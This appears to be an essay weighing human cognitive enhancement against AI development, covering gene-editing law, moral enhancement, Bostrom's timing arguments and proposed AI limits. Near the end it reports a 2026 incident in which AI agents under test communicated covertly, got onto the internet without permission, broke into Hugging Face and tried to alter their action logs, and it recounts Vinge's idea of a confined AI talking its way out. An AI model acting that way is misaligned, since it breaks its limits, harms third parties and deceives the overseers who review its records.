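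Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He said people must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

The Pope's concern is reasonable, because a company might like to blame harm on a legally separate machine. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, which would have made them responsible for damage they caused. But a being can deserve protection without being responsible for anything. A baby, for example, has rights but can't be sued. So his argument is a good reason not to let AI systems take the blame for their makers, but it doesn't show that people could never owe an AI system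 anything.

### Is teaching a kind of engineering?

Many of these arguments assume that changing a mind directly differs from teaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) notes that people already use music lessons, eyeglasses and prayer to enhance their capacities, and Gregg (2022) argues that the borders between genes, environment and culture are porous.

Learning to read shows how far teaching can change a brain. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. Learning to read had changed how the brain responded to text and speech, even in those who learned late. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so humans can't have evolved a special brain area for it.

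In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children acquire imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds largely from other people, much as they acquire literacy. She thinks culture provides mental processes as well as the information they work on. One piece of evidence is a 2016 study by Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues, who tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no sign that they could imitate. However, apes raised by humans don't acquire the full set of human abilities, so genes must make some of the difference. Heyes accepts this but thinks the inherited differences are fairly small.

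If she is right, culture can produce better minds, and the claim that culture by definition can't cause an intelligence explosion is too simple. The answer would depend on whether "design" means only what the genes build. The speed would hardly change, though, because each child would still have to acquire the mental machinery by growing up.

The moral line between teaching and genetic engineering becomes less sharp, but it doesn't disappear. A pupil can question a teacher, as Habermas says, and a society that regrets what it taught can teach the next generation something else, whereas a genetic change passes to descendants without anyone deciding again. Some teaching is also hard to undo, however, since nobody can change which language they learned first. Whether people can object to a change and reverse it seems to matter more than whether the change is direct.

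The distinction between giving a mind knowledge and altering the mind itself almost disappears for AI systems. When developers train a model on text, the same step gives it knowledge and changes the parameters it uses to think.

### The rules on heritable editing

Most laws on editing embryos either distinguish between preventing disease and improving healthy people or forbid both. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which about thirty countries have ratified, allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes and never with the aim of altering descendants' genomes. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed national policies and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice in general.

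In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. China imprisoned him for three years and in 2021 made implanting edited embryos a crime. In the United States, Congress has used a clause in the annual budget since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. Britain bans starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo but allows doctors to replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply energy, with a donor's. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025. Daughters can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to their own children, so British law allows at least one heritable change to prevent serious disease, much as Habermas would.

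In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their main concern was safety. Bruce Levine, speaking for the first group, said that scientists lacked the tools to make it safe and would lack them for at least ten years. Eric Lander and colleagues had called for a moratorium of about five years in *Nature* in 2019, and wanted countries to debate the ethics in that time.

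Neither call was legally binding, and companies and researchers kept working towards embryo editing. Each advance like that of Egli's team at Columbia makes a moratorium based on safety harder to defend. Sandel's and Habermas's objections would remain after ten years, but few of the rules are openly based on them.

Some countries have much looser rules on choosing embryos than others. American clinics may select for predicted IQ, while British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. If governments eventually allow gene editing only for disease, they will have to decide what counts as a disease of the mind. *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* gives the example of a gene, carried by 20 per cent of people, that slightly lowers intelligence. Correcting it could count as treating a disease or as enhancing healthy people, and medicine has no agreed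 way to decide which.

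## Danger, and which route should come first

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer route to a singularity than building AI, but by the end of his 1993 paper he admitted that he couldn't show this. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge took the point seriously because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

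But evolution also gave people sympathy, and nobody knows how to build that into a machine reliably. AI developers didn't start from scratch either, since they trained their systems on human writing, which is full of rivalry as well as kindness. Vinge did not expect AI to be safe. He compared a confined AI to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly, and concluded it would eventually talk its way out. He also thought rules strict enough to make an AI safe would make it less capable than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind.

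If every route is dangerous, the order in which people take them may matter a great deal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger from others. It is hard to decide which kind of technology human enhancement is.

### Power before wisdom

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could endanger everyone even if most people are decent. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five main claims, which run roughly as follows:

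1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, allows ever smaller groups to kill millions of people.
3. Among billions of people, a few will want to.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Faster science is therefore bad in one respect until effective moral enhancement exists.

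They used "moral enhancement" to mean drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair. They thought it should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

Harris called the first claim "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had said that hardly anyone could save as many people as quickly as a gunman who killed 32 within minutes. Harris replied that a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 probably saved all 290 people on board.

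Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answered that such opportunities are very rare. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but may never have the chance to save as many. They compared a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards to stand and falls if someone removes one. This is a good answer, because Harris's example shows only that a rescue can be as quick as a murder, not that people get as many chances to rescue as to kill.

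Harris's other objections are stronger. Careless or incompetent people can also cause disasters, and kinder motives wouldn't stop them. Delaying cognitive enhancement would also mean losing lives that faster medical research could have saved. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, adds that moral enhancement itself depends on scientific advances, so slowing science would delay the proposed remedy. Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never called for a pause in cognitive enhancement. They wanted both kinds of enhancement, with some of the extra research going into the moral kind.

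Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), propose giving cognitive enhancement first to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once those scientists had developed a safe and effective moral treatment, other people could have cognitive enhancement only if they accepted the moral treatment too. This might work for a pill, but an embryo can't accept a condition, and genetic selection has the best prospects of a large gain. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a moral improvement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated, since thinking well partly depends on having certain moral qualities.

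Persson and Savulescu's argument applies better to AI than to enhanced people. An enhanced child needs about 25 years to become a scientist, whereas a capable AI system can immediately help anyone who has access to it. Whether attackers would gain more than defenders probably depends on the field. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep pace in computer security, where both sides can move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

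### Enhancing people first

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to stop developing superintelligent AI and invest heavily in other options, of which they find human enhancement the most promising. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say that enhanced people might solve the alignment problem, that is, how to build AI that reliably has the goals its makers intended. They don't think the problem is impossible, but they think people at the present level of ability can't tell a real solution from one that only seems to work.

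Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with alchemists, who were often sure they were close to turning lead into gold. The alchemists' failed experiments did not kill everyone, but the two writers believe that a failed attempt at superintelligence would. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they don't.

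This hope goes well beyond the evidence. Studies of gifted children show that they later produce more papers and patents, but do not show that they become better at recognising their own mistakes. Very clever people can also reason badly about matters of life and death. Von Neumann, for example, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

Yudkowsky and Soares say enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so the AI companies would have to shut down first. They don't present enhancement as a way to win a race.

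### Would cleverer people make AI safer?

Benson-Tilsen, who publishes as tsvibt, has written one essay on why enhancing people would reduce the danger from AI and another on why enhancement might increase that danger. Both assume that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. The second also assumes that enhancement would be available to everyone.

The first essay applies the reversal test to the danger from AI and concludes that making people more intelligent would probably reduce it. A more detailed argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, building an AI that causes havoc should take fewer new ideas than building one that benefits people, so a greater supply of ideas should favor safety.

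Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to change what AI researchers think of themselves. They can now dismiss outside critics as people who don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if many people who were plainly cleverer and better informed said AGI was too dangerous to build. And if enhancement were widely available, the majority who don't want anyone to build AGI would become better at restraining the minority who do.

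The second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, divides AI research into two kinds. "Red" research takes ideas that already work and applies them on a huge scale. It needs large data centres, which governments can find and regulate. "Blue" research looks for fundamentally new ideas and needs little more than clever people with ordinary computers. Enhancement would probably speed up blue research more, because blue research depends more on difficult ideas. Governments would also find blue research harder to control.

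Regulation might not speed up nearly as much. It depends on explaining the danger to voters and officials, giving them time to think, and negotiating agreements. Most of those people would already be adults, so enhancing children would not help them.

Cognitive enhancement could do harm if it sped up research but not politics. Suppose that researchers are 20 years from dangerous AI and 40 years from solving alignment, and that campaigners need 15 years to secure a worldwide ban. Without enhancement, the ban comes five years before dangerous AI. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, dangerous AI arrives in 10 years, which is five years before the ban and 10 years before alignment is solved.

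Alignment might even gain less than other AI research. Someone trying to make AI more capable can test many ideas at once, combine the ones that work and see the results quickly. Benson-Tilsen thinks the most important alignment problems appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and that researchers must understand each obstacle before tackling the next. Adding researchers would therefore help alignment less, and patience and good judgement would matter as much as IQ.

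These points answer the reversal test by giving a reason why the present level of intelligence might be better than a higher one. Existing institutions have adapted to people as they are and could be unable to cope with a sudden change. Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to do more good than harm.

Which essay is right may depend on whether governments ban the largest AI projects. While companies can freely build larger systems, red research provides much of the danger, and a few thousand extra geniuses would add little to it. Enhanced children would also probably grow up too late to help. Under a ban, blue research would become the main danger. Enhanced people would speed up that research, but they would also have time to grow up and help reduce the danger.

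### Could enhanced people be the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares say there is no great "human alignment" problem, because enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They accept that a group of geniuses in charge of superintelligence might try to seize power. To prevent this, they suggest starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in an institution with good incentives.

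That advice suits adults, whose character other people can judge, but not the genetic methods that Benson-Tilsen considers most likely to work, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic.

The second essay describes other ways cognitive enhancement might go wrong. The first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless and pass that trait on to their children. The children might form a close group and all make the same mistakes. More generally, raising IQ without raising wisdom could be like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

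A reader with a self-reported IQ of about 145 made a related objection in the discussion below the essay. Millions of people are at least that intelligent, the reader argued, but almost none of them work on the dangers of AI, so intelligence seems to have little to do with good strategic judgment. This is weak evidence, because many of those people may have judged the danger small or have no way to work on it. It does suggest that higher IQs alone would not make people agree about AI.

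Still, a malicious genius would probably be less dangerous than a malicious AI of equal ability. A person has to eat and sleep, thinks at human speed and can't copy themselves. People also have long experience judging human motives, though they often get them wrong.

### What if AI arrives first?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement will be almost useless for making AGI safe if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be confident it will. Today's systems may owe most of their ability to copying what people have already worked out, and might lack whatever lets people form new concepts. Recent mathematical proofs by AI make this somewhat harder to believe.

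Benson-Tilsen also uses a calculation to argue that enhancement is worth speeding up even if AGI is probably close. Suppose that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that AGI arrives and kills everyone, and that enhanced people would end the danger as soon as they were ready. Humanity's chance of surviving until then would be 0.95^50, or 7.7 per cent, if it took 50 years, and 0.95^40, or 12.9 per cent, if it took 40. Having enhanced people ready ten years sooner would therefore raise the chance of survival by about 5 percentage points, exactly as much as a ten-year pause in AI development would.

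| Yearly chance that AGI arrives | Survival if help comes in 50 years | Survival if help comes in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 30% | Under one in 50 million | Under one in a million |

The result depends heavily on the yearly risk. At 30 per cent, not an extreme figure given how quickly AI has improved, the benefit almost disappears. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If their chance of success were one in five, the benefit would shrink from 5 points to one.

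In the discussion of the second essay, Benson-Tilsen guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 or 10 years. If the children then needed 25 years to grow up and train, they could start work in 30 to 35 years. Yudkowsky and Soares think the enhanced people would need further years or decades after that, so a ban on dangerous AI might have to last about half a century. Enhancing adults could be much quicker in principle, but nobody has a method that seems likely to produce a large gain.

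### Building safe AI first

Many people who work on AI would reverse the order, making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement and everything else. A safe superintelligence could probably design better and safer treatments than people could, and it would be available long before the first enhanced children grew up. It could also help protect people from the dangers of other technologies, whereas enhancement would not solve alignment by itself.

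The weakness of this plan is that enhancement was supposed to help make AI safe. Developers hope to use AI for this as well. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have already outperformed human experts on one AI safety research problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its solution. This is a serious worry about the final steps, but researchers can test AI's work on many smaller problems before they have to rely on it for the largest.

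It is unclear how well people can supervise AI in the meantime. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 AI agents on computer security tests. The agents were supposed to be cut off from each other, but they communicated through a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. Systems like these may be useful for safety research, but people can't yet trust them to do it unsupervised.

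A middle course is to build AI that is good at biology but limited in other ways, and use it to develop cognitive enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this favourably. It would shorten the laboratory work but not the time enhanced children take to grow up, so it would most help methods that work on adults.

### Is it good to hasten a singularity at all?

*Astronomical waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that, with very advanced technology, the accessible part of the universe could support an enormous number of happy people, and that each year before humanity settles it is a year without those people. It conservatively estimates that every second of delay loses the potential for a hundred trillion human lives.

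Bostrom concluded that this favors safety over speed, although it sounds like an overwhelming argument for speed. Suppose a settled universe would flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while lowering existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) by one percentage point would gain a hundredth, equivalent to 10 million years. A utilitarian who counts all possible future people should therefore accept a very long delay for a small gain in safety.

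The calculation assumes that creating a happy person is as good as giving the same amount of happiness to someone who already exists. But on a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people. Speed matters much more on this view, because people alive today would benefit from a technology that cured ageing only if it came before they died.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers how developing superintelligence would affect people now alive, and compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In the paper's simplest model, a launch would raise average life expectancy even with a risk of up to 97 per cent that everyone dies. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would let them live for 1,400, a 3 per cent chance of success gives them an average of 42 years.

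Later models in the paper allow for other factors, such as extra years being worth less to someone who already has many. In these models, accepting a high risk is still often the better choice. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A pause can make sense even on this view, as a rough calculation shows. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If an immediate launch had a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, waiting a year would benefit people now alive if it cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Safety research might easily achieve that at first, when developers can study a nearly finished system, but then progress might become too slow to justify further delay. On the view in *Astronomical waste*, a year's delay would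 be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

The two papers disagree mainly because they count different people. Bostrom does not claim that only those now alive matter. In the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic feared that readers would use the paper as a general argument for speed, and Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view might be one part of a more complicated ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström nonetheless classes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

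The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient can decide whether to take the risk, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people, many of whom would rather have 40 safe years than a small chance of 1,400. Superintelligence is also not the only possible treatment, since ordinary medical research may lengthen lives too.

### Limits and bans

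Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring cures years or decades sooner. They still want governments to be able to slow it down, because it could leave society too little time to adapt, weaken human control over AI, and give one company or state enough power to ignore everyone else. A country that expected a rival to gain such an advantage might attack first.

Besides limits on how fast AI abilities may grow, they suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, keep some automated research on isolated networks, and develop tools to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to hold back every company except one it favours.

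Some American politicians want to go further. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. None of these proposals is law.

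Vinge would have expected them all to fail. He argued that forbidding a technology with such large advantages "merely assures that someone else will get them first". That is a good objection to a ban in one country, and it is why Chan and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily. His argument is too pessimistic as a general rule, because dozens of countries have banned heritable gene editing and almost nobody has defied the bans. But a country gives up little by not editing embryos, and could give up a great deal of money and military power by forgoing advanced AI.

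Some AI companies also favour limits. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the laboratories agree how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, one of Chan's co-authors, suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

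OpenAI's proposal resembles Bostrom's plan to move quickly and then pause. Both would let companies keep most of the benefits of speed, but only if developers can tell when to stop and their systems are still safe to study at that point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing, so a system can be dangerous before anyone decides to deploy it.
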